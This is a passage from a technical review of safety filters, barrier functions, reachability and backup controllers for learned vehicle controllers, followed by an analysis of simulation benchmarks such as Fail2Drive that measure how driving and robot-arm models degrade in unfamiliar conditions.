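Berberich and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system with three state variables and 200 recorded samples. With the data alone, they could design a stabilising controller only when the noise stayed below 0.02, with inputs of up to 1. With prior knowledge alone, they could always design one, but its guarantee was weaker than with data alone when the noise was low. Combining the two gave the best guarantee at every noise level they tried. They also fitted a single model by least squares and designed the best controller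 for it. This controller did well on the true system but would have destabilised other systems that the prior knowledge allowed, so they could not have guaranteed beforehand that it would work.

The guarantee requires a linear system that doesn't change, correct prior bounds, and noise that stays within its bound. If the two sets don't overlap, at least one of these assumptions is false. An overlap doesn't prove that they are all true. For example, a tyre that loses pressure after the recording can move the real system out of the set.

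### Filters that change an action as little as possible

Robust design of this kind replaces the learned policy, whereas a safety filter keeps the policy and corrects individual actions, so it also works with neural networks that are too complicated to analyse. The filter has to check for more than immediate collisions. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall, has not collided yet but can no longer brake in time.

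Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, gave a condition that rules out such states. The designer picks a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. It is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available action for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ increases with $h$ and $\alpha(0) = 0$. A common choice is $\alpha(h) = kh$ with a positive rate $k$. The margin then satisfies $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-kt}$, so it may shrink but cannot become negative. Far from the edge, the machine may approach quickly, and on the edge it may go no further.

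If the machine follows $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter applies the action

$$u^\star = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $U$ contains the actions the machine can physically carry out. If the learned action already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged. The problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very fast. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this form have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

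### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

Let $d$ be the gap to the obstacle, $v$ the car's speed and $u$ its acceleration, so that $\dot{d} = -v$ and $\dot{v} = u$. If the car can brake at $b$, an emergency stop takes $v^2/(2b)$ metres. The distance left over is a natural barrier function:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{vu}{b}$$

Requiring $dh/dt \ge -kh$ and solving for $u$ gives

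$$u \le b\left(\frac{kh}{v} - 1\right)$$

With $d = 50$ metres, $v = 20$ metres per second, $b = 6$ metres per second squared and $k = 1$ per second, $h$ is 16.7 metres and the limit on $u$ is about $-1$ metre per second squared. The filter does nothing if the learned policy already brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but if the policy would hold its speed, the filter brakes at about 1 metre per second squared. The required braking rises as the margin shrinks and reaches its maximum, $b$, at $h = 0$, so a permitted action always exists, provided that the car can brake that hard.

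A barrier function without the braking limit does not have this property. Ames and colleagues began with a cruise-control rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. This gives $h = d - 1.8v$, with $d$ in metres and $v$ in metres per second. At 30 metres per second, the rule allows a gap of 60 metres to a stationary obstacle, but a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. In their first simulation, the car approached slower traffic and the filter commanded accelerations outside the usual comfort limits. They then derived barrier functions that account for the available braking force.

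Now suppose that the road is slippery and the true braking limit is 3 metres per second squared instead of 6. From 20 metres per second the car needs 66.7 metres to stop and has only 50, so a collision is already unavoidable, although the filter calculates a comfortable margin. If the learned policy commands a constant speed, the filter begins with gentle braking and the car hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second. Braking as hard as possible from the start would only have reduced this to 10, because the filter had already let the car approach too fast.

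*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet ones and 0.2 to 0.4 for icy ones. Multiplying the coefficient by the acceleration of gravity gives the maximum braking deceleration on a flat road. A limit of 3 m/s² therefore suggests ice, but a wet road can also be too slippery for the car to stop in time. At the bottom of the wet range, the limit is 3.9 m/s² and the car needs 51 metres to stop, one more than it has. In this example, the domain knowledge cannot guarantee safety in the corner case, whatever the learned policy does from that point on.

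### Predictive filters and reachability

It is hard to find a formula like $d - v^2/(2b)$ for a drone or a car in a skid. A predictive safety filter avoids the problem by planning a few seconds ahead. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the idea to cars near their physical limits. In its basic form, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{learned}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \quad x_i \in X, \quad u_i \in U, \quad x_N \in S$$

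where $X$ contains the states that satisfy the constraints and $S$ is a smaller set in which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car, $S$ might contain every state in which it has stopped at the roadside. The car carries out $u_0$ and the filter plans again. If a plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step, because the rest of the old plan followed by the known controller is still available. This argument works only if the car ends up where the model predicted, or if the plan includes enough margin to cover the difference.

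A car with a safety filter could satisfy every constraint and still drive badly, for example by weaving from side to side within its lane forever. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds conditions that make the machine settle on its target.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest set of states that any filter could protect. It works backwards in time from failure. Let $\ell(x)$ be the present safety margin, such as the distance to the edge of the track. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur if the controller acts as well as possible and a disturbance $w$ acts as badly as possible:

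$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}$$

From a state with a positive value, the controller can avoid failure over the period considered, under any disturbance within the assumed bounds. For the braking car without disturbances, and with enough time to stop, the edge of the set of such states is again $d = v^2/(2b)$. Larger systems require much more computation. A grid with 100 points for each of eight state variables has $10^{16}$ points.

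In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to approximate the value for an eight-variable car model. The network also receives the shape of the track ahead and an assumed friction coefficient, so the safe set changes with the road. In simulation, the filter kept the car on the track in 11 layouts absent from training, at every friction level tested. It also kept a full-size car within its boundaries while a professional driver deliberately approached them. Sahin and colleagues still call the learned set uncertified, because an approximation can be wrong somewhere. They also warn that a filter that assumes more grip than the road provides will classify unrecoverable states as recoverable.

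### Switching to a verified backup

Another approach is to keep a simple controller as a backup. In the Simplex architecture, a complicated controller normally runs the machine, and a decision rule hands over to a simple, verified controller while the backup can still recover the machine. The complicated controller can be any neural network, because the proof relies only on the backup, the decision rule and the model that connects them.

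The handover can be partial. Németh and Gáspár, at the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, use a supervisor that keeps the learned controller's signal within a fixed range around a robust controller's signal. They design the robust controller to tolerate any deviation within that range. If the learned steering command falls outside it, the supervisor replaces the command with the nearest permitted value.

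*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to decide when to switch from a learned policy to a backup manoeuvre. In model predictive shielding, a computer simulates one more step under the learned policy, followed by the backup manoeuvre. If this path stays safe and ends in a state where the backup can keep the machine safe, the learned policy keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over. The machine always has a safe backup path, because the previous check confirmed one. A related method, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the learned policy can run before the backup has to start. Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper leaves the learned policy in control in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in more.

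These methods can intervene unnecessarily because they test the backup instead of what the learned policy is about to do. Suppose a car is about to change lanes around a stopped lorry and its backup is to brake in its own lane. The filter can interrupt the lane change even if it is safe, because the car could no longer brake in time.

The choice of backup can matter even more on a slippery road. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulated a three-lane motorway with obstacles on a patch of black ice. The friction coefficient fell from 1.0 to 0.25, and the filters received no information about the change until the car reached the ice. At 10 metres per second, four filters whose only backup was braking failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials. Kim and colleagues' own filter could brake, change lanes to the left or right, or continue under the normal controller. With these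 extra options, it avoided failure in all 100 trials despite the late information, although by the rule of three its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

The same experiment casts doubt on making the smallest possible change, because a small correction now can leave too few actions available for a later one. One version had the same four options but always chose the one that changed the current action least, and it failed in 34% of trials. The successful version first chose the option that left the widest range of actions open, then looked for the smallest change.

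### Shields built from rules about the order of events

Some driving rules depend on what has happened so far, not just on position and speed. An example is "After the light turns red, do not enter the junction until it turns green." Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Software turns each rule into a small automaton that tracks what the rule currently requires, and combines it with a finite-state model of the car and its surroundings. It then works backwards from violations to find every state in which a violation has become unavoidable. The resulting shield blocks any action that could lead to such a state. Model predictive shielding is also called shielding but does not need temporal logic.

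In a coarse version of the braking example, a car is some number of free cells away from an obstacle. At each step it raises its speed by one cell per step, lowers it by one or keeps it, and then moves. It needs $2 + 1 = 3$ free cells to stop from speed 3, and one to stop from speed 2. If the car is at speed 2 with four free cells ahead, accelerating would not cause an immediate collision, but it would leave the car at speed 3 with one free cell, which is too few to stop, so the shield removes that option. The shield permits the car to keep its speed, because that leaves two free cells and the car needs only one to stop.

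The guarantee covers every sequence of events in the finite model, however rare, but not events the model leaves out. For example, if the model leaves out icy roads, on which the car needs two steps to slow down by one unit, the shield will permit speeds from which the car cannot stop in time.

### Wrong models and filters that adapt

The braking limit is only one of many quantities that a model can get wrong. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that Intel and Mobileye used in their test fleet. Its minimum gap for following another car extends the braking formula:

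$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is its guaranteed braking, and $b_f$ is the front car's maximum braking. Koopman and colleagues list worn or overheated brakes, tyre condition, bends and slopes among the things that change these values. On a one-in-ten downhill slope, gravity reduces a braking limit of 6 metres per second squared to about 5, and stopping from 20 metres per second takes 40 metres instead of 33.

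Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula, though correctly derived, can miss collisions because it compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while a lorry ahead travels at 20 and can brake only at 3. Ignoring reaction time, the car stops in 56 metres and the lorry in 67, so the formula permits a gap of zero. But the car closes 10 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so if it starts less than 10 metres behind, it hits the lorry while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues added an equation for this case.

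The usual way to handle uncertain parameters is to make the filter robust or adaptive. A robust filter requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst parameter value within known bounds, while an adaptive filter estimates the value during operation. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026), the adaptive filter pushes its estimate towards values that make the condition stricter as the machine nears the edge of the safe set. Kamaldar proved that this filter permits every action the corresponding robust filter permits. It can also keep the machine safe without ever finding the true value, as it did in a simulation of cruise control with unknown drag.

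However, Kamaldar's proof assumes that the effect of a given braking force is known, so it does not cover a road that limits the force itself. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş and van Wijk, 2026) comes closer to covering this case because it also allows unknown parameters in how actions affect the machine. Its filter predicts the backup manoeuvre with estimated parameters and tightens the constraints to cover the remaining error. This requires correct bounds on that error.

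Adaptation may also come too late. In the example with the obstacle, the filter first brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The car can deliver this whether the road's limit is 3 or 6, so its response doesn't distinguish the two roads until the filter commands more than 3, about 0.6 seconds later. On the road with the lower limit, the collision was already unavoidable before braking started. This is again the problem of persistent excitation, since gentle driving reveals little about the limits of grip. A filter that starts with an optimistic value may correct it too late, so it has to start with a cautious one or get information about the road from another source. Engineers can also add a learned correction to the physical model, but the data used to fit it may have the same gaps.

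*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) presents a method that does not need an accurate friction estimate. It combines a simple vehicle model with measurements of how the car's body responds, and limits the average of the worst outcomes. The safety guarantee bounds the probability of a violation at each step, so the probability over many steps can be much higher. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps would be 63%.

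### Errors in what the controller perceives

Even a perfect model needs correct inputs. If the measured gap can be off by 2 metres and the measured speed by 0.5 metres per second, a robust filter has to use the worst combination, a gap of 48 metres and a speed of 20.5 metres per second. With the same $b$ and $k$, the required braking then rises from 1 to 2.2 metres per second squared. This method works for errors with a known bound, but there is no such bound for a pedestrian whom the camera system fails to detect.

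A camera can also supply the missing information about friction before the car reaches a slippery stretch. In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) use a neural network to estimate tyre grip from an image. To protect against malicious changes to the image, they add random noise to many copies of it and take the median of the estimates. From the spread of the estimates, they calculate an interval that is certain to contain the median for any change to the image up to a chosen size. A robust steering controller then has to work for every value in the interval. Allowing for larger changes widens the interval and makes the driving more cautious.

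The proof also needs a limit on how far the median is from the true value when nobody has tampered with the image, which Yang and colleagues assume. Nothing guarantees that this limit holds on a road surface missing from the network's training data. The guarantee for the controller then depends on how the network behaves outside that data, which was the original problem.

### The price of caution

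Designing for the worst case avoids some of these failures, but the car pays for it on every ordinary day. For the car 50 metres from an obstacle, the choice looks like this:

| Braking limit in the filter | Highest speed allowed | Result if the true limit is 6 | Result if the true limit is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 24.5 m/s (88 km/h) | Stops in time | Hits the obstacle at 17.3 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 17.3 m/s (62 km/h) | Stops in time, but drives slower than necessary | Stops in time |

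Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would use a car that always kept the following distance needed on an icy hill. They propose dividing the operating conditions into small regions, such as flat dry roads and icy slopes, and proving safety within each. The car can then drive faster on dry roads, but the only remaining uncertainty is whether it has identified the right region, so it still has to recognise ice.

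The filter by Sahin and colleagues uses a similar idea with a continuous friction value. On the unfamiliar tracks, it intervened almost as rarely as filters built for each track. The intervention rates were within 1.2 percentage points of each other, and the average speeds were within 0.09 metres per second. This is good evidence that a filter for many conditions need not be overcautious, as long as it receives the right friction value.

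Some loss of performance is harder to avoid. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that restricting a learned system or replacing it with a traditional one works in many applications but limits what the learned system can do. If the backup takes over in every unfamiliar situation, the learned policy contributes nothing where a better response would be most valuable.

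### When no action satisfies the constraints

A filter can also be left with no permitted action. In Kamaldar's simulation of a drone flying through a narrow gate in an unknown crosswind, the robust filter failed entirely because allowing for the worst wind ruled out every action. With the adaptive filter, the drone got through. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses a related cause, limits that change over time on what the machine can do, by letting the barrier condition change too.

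Delays and failed calculations can also leave a filter without a usable answer. At 20 metres per second, a position measurement that is a tenth of a second old is off by 2 metres. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists several requirements for a filter, including fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, feasible corrections and a fallback for when optimisation fails.

Adaptation and fast computers do not help if the constraints really conflict. Suppose a car must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, and at no more than 3 to avoid being hit from behind. The quadratic program then has no solution, and the barrier condition does not determine which collision would be worse. Designers can let the program violate one constraint for a penalty, but they have to choose the penalty in advance, and the safety proof no longer covers that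 constraint.

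## Simulation tests that measure the loss of performance

Theory explains how a controller can fail outside its training data, but not how much performance a particular driving network loses there. To measure the loss, testers have to compare familiar and unfamiliar conditions that are otherwise alike. This is nearly impossible on public roads but fairly easy in a simulator.

Much of this work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator in which a network drives a virtual car through towns with traffic. Early tests changed many things at once. NoCrash, from 2019, tested networks in a new town and new weather, and CARNOVEL, from 2020, put them in unfamiliar scenes such as hills and roundabouts. A lower score on a roundabout doesn't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity, because a roundabout may be harder than a straight road even for a driver who knows it well.

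### One change at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, averaging about 220 metres. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic settings. The familiar route has a standard CARLA situation of the kind that networks train on, and the other route makes one change to it. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road on the familiar route and a deer crosses at the same place on the changed one. The changes come in 17 scenario classes, grouped into four categories, and the benchmark's rules forbid training on any of them.

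The generalization gap is the relative difference between the two scores:

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{familiar}}}{M_{\text{familiar}}}$$

$M$ can be any measure of performance. The simplest is the success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without a collision or other infraction. PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, succeeded on 85.0% of the familiar routes and 58.0% of the changed ones. Its gap is $100 \times (58.0 - 85.0)/85.0 = -31.8$, a loss of 31.8%.

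Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, running each three times:

| Model | Main input | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
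| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average loss is 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. Relative and absolute losses can rank models differently. UniAD lost 8.7 points and TransFuser++ lost 17.4, but UniAD's relative loss is larger because it started from a much lower score. A model with a small loss can also still drive poorly, as Orion has the smallest loss in the table but fails more than half of the changed routes.

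The table doesn't show whether pretraining on images and text helped. SimLingo is built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of both, and it lost the second most performance. Orion, which also contains a language model, lost the least.

### Where the losses were

Gerstenecker and colleagues focused their breakdown by type of change on the four models that drove reliably on the familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. This is sensible because relative changes become erratic when the starting score is very low. UniAD's score, for instance, rose by 84% in one category, from about 7 to 13 points out of 100.

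These figures are based on the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

| Category | What the car faces | Average loss, four strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It needs an action that training rarely showed, such as waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
| Visual, lateral | It must steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout | 33.6% |
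| Visual, longitudinal | It must slow down or stop for something that looks unfamiliar | 7.2% |
| Robustness | Something unfamiliar is nearby but calls for no reaction | 4.4% |

The networks performed fairly well when an object looked new but required a familiar response. Three of the four were unaffected by snow, stickers or other textures on stop signs. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs, but it had usually recognised the sign and stopped too far from the line. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, visible legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. In one image, HiP-AD marked an animal's legs as a pedestrian.

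On fully blocked roads, the right response was to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear. PlanT 2.0 had a performance loss of 69.5% on these roads. TransFuser++ had the smallest loss, at 26.7%. In one example, however, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed, so better detection alone would not have prevented that collision.

In another class, a large wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from nearly 100 points to zero. SimLingo sometimes planned a path along the road in the photograph and described a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, although its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, should detect a flat surface whatever is printed on it.

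The construction sites may be the most informative case. When the testers removed the main warning sign but left the rest of the site in place, TransFuser++ fell from 33 points to zero and SimLingo lost about a quarter of its score. PlanT 2.0 depended on the traffic cones, and fell from 100 points to zero when the testers removed them and left only the large warning sign. The models had apparently learned to change lanes when they met a certain arrangement of objects, which is a clear example of shortcut learning.

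The same associations can also make a controller react when it doesn't need to. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that was on the centre line but did not block its lane, probably because CARLA's construction sites have cones in similar positions.

### A planner that knows where everything is

A network that drives from camera images can fail because it doesn't detect an obstacle or because it detects the obstacle and responds wrongly. PlanT's results help to distinguish these causes, because the simulator gives it a list of objects and their positions, so it can't fail to detect them. PlanT had the best score of the seven models on the familiar routes, but on the changed routes it fell behind TransFuser++, which drives from sensor data.

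Perfect detection therefore does not remove the generalization gap, at least for this planner, so much of the problem must lie in how it maps the scene to an action. PlanT could learn which familiar sets of objects call for a lane change without learning the general rule that a car cannot drive through occupied space. Either would lead to the same actions in the training data, just as the two cars with different steering fitted the same recordings.

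Perception errors may still contribute to failures in the other networks. When testers parked cars at odd angles, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often predicted the usual CARLA angle regardless of the actual one, though TransFuser++ sometimes still got past the parked cars.

### Unfamiliar or just harder

Comparing a pair of routes isolates the effect of the introduced change, but the change can make the route harder as well as less familiar. This makes some of the largest losses hard to interpret, because the routes with fully blocked roads, walls, or pedestrians walking along the lane in front of the car are paired with familiar routes that have no obstacle. On the pedestrian routes, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7 points, and it collided in 87% of runs. The familiar route is an open road, while the changed one requires following slow, unpredictable people, so some of the loss might remain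 even after plenty of practice.

The construction-site routes are much more closely matched in difficulty. The car has to change lanes on both, and removing a sign or a few cones barely makes the manoeuvre more difficult. A fall from 100 to zero there is good evidence that the controller depends on a cue. The 53.6% loss for behaviour probably reflects both a new situation and a harder task.

Each class also has only about six pairs on average, so the results for a single class come from very few routes. Even the totals are somewhat noisy. With 100 routes on each side, a rough 95% margin for the difference between two success rates is 12 to 14 percentage points. This ignores the pairing and the repeated runs, both of which should narrow the margin. PlanT's 27-point fall is far outside this range, while Orion's 6-point fall is within it.

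### The rule-based driver

Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a driver with hand-written rules, PDMLite-F2D. Its harmonic mean fell by only 1.7%, from 96.3 to 94.6. This comparison can't show that rules generalize where learning fails, because the researchers had extended an older program, PDMLite, specifically to handle the new scenarios. PDMLite-F2D also receives privileged information from the simulator. The learned models were not prepared for the new scenarios, and only PlanT received privileged information.

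PDMLite-F2D shows that nearly all the changed routes can be completed, which was its purpose. A fair test of the rules would need scenarios that their developers had not prepared for.

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine about half a metre into the lane, leaving a gap of at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The rule-based driver supplied with Fail2Drive hit the machine in all 36 runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, two newer networks that had learned from this driver's demonstrations, also hit it every time, whereas HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of 36 runs. Hand-written rules can evidently omit situations, just as datasets can, and networks that imitate a rule-based driver may inherit the omission.

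### Newer systems on the same routes

As models have improved on familiar routes, their scores on changed routes have also risen, but the gap has not closed. In the results that Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected in *BLUE*, BridgeDrive succeeds on 95.0% of familiar routes and 75.0% of changed ones, TFv6 on 93.3% and 70.7%, and BevAD, another recent model, on 83.3% and 68.7%. BridgeDrive succeeds much more often than TransFuser++ in both conditions, but its relative loss of 21.1% is almost the same.

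More training can help in some categories. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) continues SimLingo's training using runs in which the network itself drives, similar to DAgger. The average score across the four categories of changed routes rose from 58.8 to 68.8. The largest gain, 30.8 points, was in behaviour, where the losses had been worst. However, the original SimLingo did better on the robustness routes.

Adding hand-designed parts around a fixed network has produced the smallest gaps so far. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based check can reject the network's planned path, and a recovery planner then proposes a replacement such as braking, steering around the obstacle or reversing. The driving score improved more on the changed routes than on the familiar ones, mostly because the cars avoided collisions. Some of those runs ended with the car stopped, unable to find an acceptable path.

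*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined driving networks with a set of skills. One skill computes a path around an obstacle from its measured size and the free space on the road. With this system, the BridgeDrive network succeeded on 99.0% of familiar routes and 94.0% of changed routes, a relative loss of only 5.1%.

This test has the same preparation problem, because Huang and colleagues used 68 of the 200 Fail2Drive routes to revise and check the system. They also report how an earlier version performed before any revision on Fail2Drive. Averaged over familiar and changed routes, the earlier version raised the success rate of the AutoMoT network from 64% to 82%, and the final version raised it to 89%. SimLingo's success rate rose from 67% to 80% with the earlier version and to 92% with the final one. Between half and three quarters of the improvement therefore came before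 anyone adjusted the system to this benchmark, and that early improvement is more persuasive than the near-closure of the gap.

AutoMoT's success rate rose from 69% to 95% on the 132 routes not used in development, though some of those routes may contain the same kinds of change as the routes used for revision.

### When the score rewards a collision

CARLA's driving score can mislead a paired test in these conditions, because it can rank a driver that hits an obstacle above one that stops. Bulat and colleagues gradually narrowed the gap between two parked cars until the road was closed. When the gap was too narrow to pass, SimLingo drove into the cars every time and received an average driving score of 52.2. The three drivers that stopped every time scored between 37.8 and 40.6, because stopping left most of the route unfinished. The score does not always favour the collision, as BridgeDrive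 also drove on every time and averaged 36.1.

Bulat and colleagues therefore scored whether the car attempts a passage separately from whether it gets through without contact. The separate scores showed that even networks that reliably stopped for a blocked road did not reliably wait for a safe gap in traffic, a weakness that an overall score can hide. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, each driver faced 29 test situations with gaps too short to cross safely under the researchers' timing rule. The rule-based driver waited in 13 of them, TFv6 in 6, BridgeDrive in 3, and the other learned models in none.

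They also ran a tightly controlled version of the changed-object test, placing 14 different objects at the roadside one at a time. Each reached half a metre into the lane and left about 8 metres free. TFv6 drove past twelve of them every time, but failed to pass a vending machine in two of three runs and a plastic chair in two of three. Every object left the same amount of space, so the object itself seems to have made the difference. The test needs repeating, because there were only four failures in 42 runs.

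The CARLA simulator itself adds noise to driving scores. Bulat and colleagues repeated one run with identical settings and got scores of 53.7 and 32.2, because the physics calculations diverged after a collision. A difference of a few points between two models on a handful of routes is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Robot arms and a warehouse

The same pattern appears outside driving. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects according to written instructions, and many recent models complete nearly all of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the conditions around these tasks. *See What Matters* (2026) describes it as having 10,030 variants with seven kinds of change, including changes to the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the wording of the instruction.

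In *RoboSeed* (2026), one model succeeded on 96.75% of the standard tasks and, without further training, on 80.03% of the changed ones. This relative loss of 17.3% is close to the figures for driving. The model's success rate was 94.9% with new lighting and 94.1% with new backgrounds, but only 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with a different starting pose. A newer model in *E0.5* (2026) reached 88.8% overall, but only about 84% with each of the last two changes.

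A new starting pose puts the arm in states that the demonstrations may hardly cover, so a poor result fits imitation learning theory. But the categories differ in how severe the changes are, and *RoboSeed* warns against reading the differences between them as causal.

Resistance to one kind of change is also a poor guide to resistance to another. One model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost no performance when testers reworded the instructions, because a separate planner handles the language before the part that moves the arm. When they moved the camera, its success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points to 9.8%. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. Some of these changes, such as altering how strongly the arm responds to commands, leave the camera image unchanged. Across nine models,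 training on visual changes did not help with these nonvisual ones.

Bulat and colleagues tested a simulated warehouse robot on gaps between stacks of cartons. The original policy stopped in all 15 trials where the gap was too narrow, but it passed cleanly in only 11 of the 35 trials where there was room. After further training with other obstacles, it passed cleanly in all 35 but drove into the cartons in all 15 trials where it should have stopped. If the testers had included only passable gaps, they would have recorded a large improvement in generalization and missed the loss of a safe behaviour.

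### A planner that did better on unfamiliar roads

New conditions don't always lower performance. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner in a simulator on streets, intersections and roundabouts in the Italian city of Parma, then tested it on motorways and other urban areas absent from its training. Collisions fell slightly, from 3.75% of episodes to 2.75%, and the share of episodes in which the car stayed on the road surface rose from 93.75% to 98%.

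Ceresini and colleagues explain that motorways are easier because they have fewer sharp turns and close encounters. Their videos show that the planner had more trouble staying in the centre of the lane at motorway speeds, which were outside its training data. This loss doesn't show in the average because the test is unpaired. Testing a planner trained on motorways on the same episodes would show how much better the original planner could have done.

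They also suggest that their planner transfers well because it receives a simplified overhead map of the scene instead of camera images. That may partly explain the result, but PlanT works from object positions and still lost almost a third of its success rate. A blocked road requires the planner to change its behaviour, which a motorway mostly does not.

### From a simulated loss to a real one

Paired simulation can show that a specific change causes a specific network to fail, and sometimes which part of the network is responsible. With well-matched pairs, such as construction sites with and without cones, it does this better than any road test could. It measures the size of the loss less reliably, because the result depends on the simulator and the changes chosen.

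CARLA has few objects and arranges them in much the same way each time. A network trained there may see cones in one standard pattern thousands of times, which makes the shortcut unusually easy to learn. A company's fleet will have recorded roadworks in many different layouts, so its network's performance might drop much less when a sign is missing. But real roads also vary in ways that CARLA doesn't include, so the simulation alone can't establish whether 22.8% is too high or too low for real vehicles.

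The 17 classes are also not a random sample of traffic. For example, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz had already found in earlier work that PlanT was sensitive to cones. Choosing changes that are likely to expose a weakness is a good way to find faults, but the average loss of performance over those changes is not an estimate of the loss in unfamiliar conditions in general.

The figures also contain no information about how often the changes occur. Suppose that PlanT's success rates held on real roads and that a share $q$ of all trips included a change like those in the benchmark. The overall success rate would be

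$$85.0\,(1-q) + 58.0\,q = 85.0 - 27.0\,q$$

in percent. If one trip in ten were affected, it would be 82.3%, and if one in 10,000 were, it would be 84.997%, which no ordinary road trial could distinguish from 85%. The simulator supplies the 27 points, but $q$ has to come from records of real traffic. Severity is missing as well, since stopping too far from a line and hitting a pedestrian can each count as one failed route.

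Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that good results in CARLA are necessary but not sufficient for safety on real roads. This seems right for networks trained in CARLA, because a network that cannot handle a missing cone there is unlikely to do better on real roads. It is less clear for networks trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because its images look artificial.

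## Simulation tests of hand-written rules, learned planners and language models

Fail2Drive did not settle whether written knowledge generalizes better than learned behaviour. Several other experiments test rules in scenes they were not written for. The results conflict, mostly because a rule-based planner can only choose among the manoeuvres its designers gave it.

### PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge

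Much of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator that draws on about 1,280 hours of recorded driving. The planner receives a map and the true positions of all road users, so nuPlan tests decisions, not perception. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines measures such as collisions, progress and comfort.

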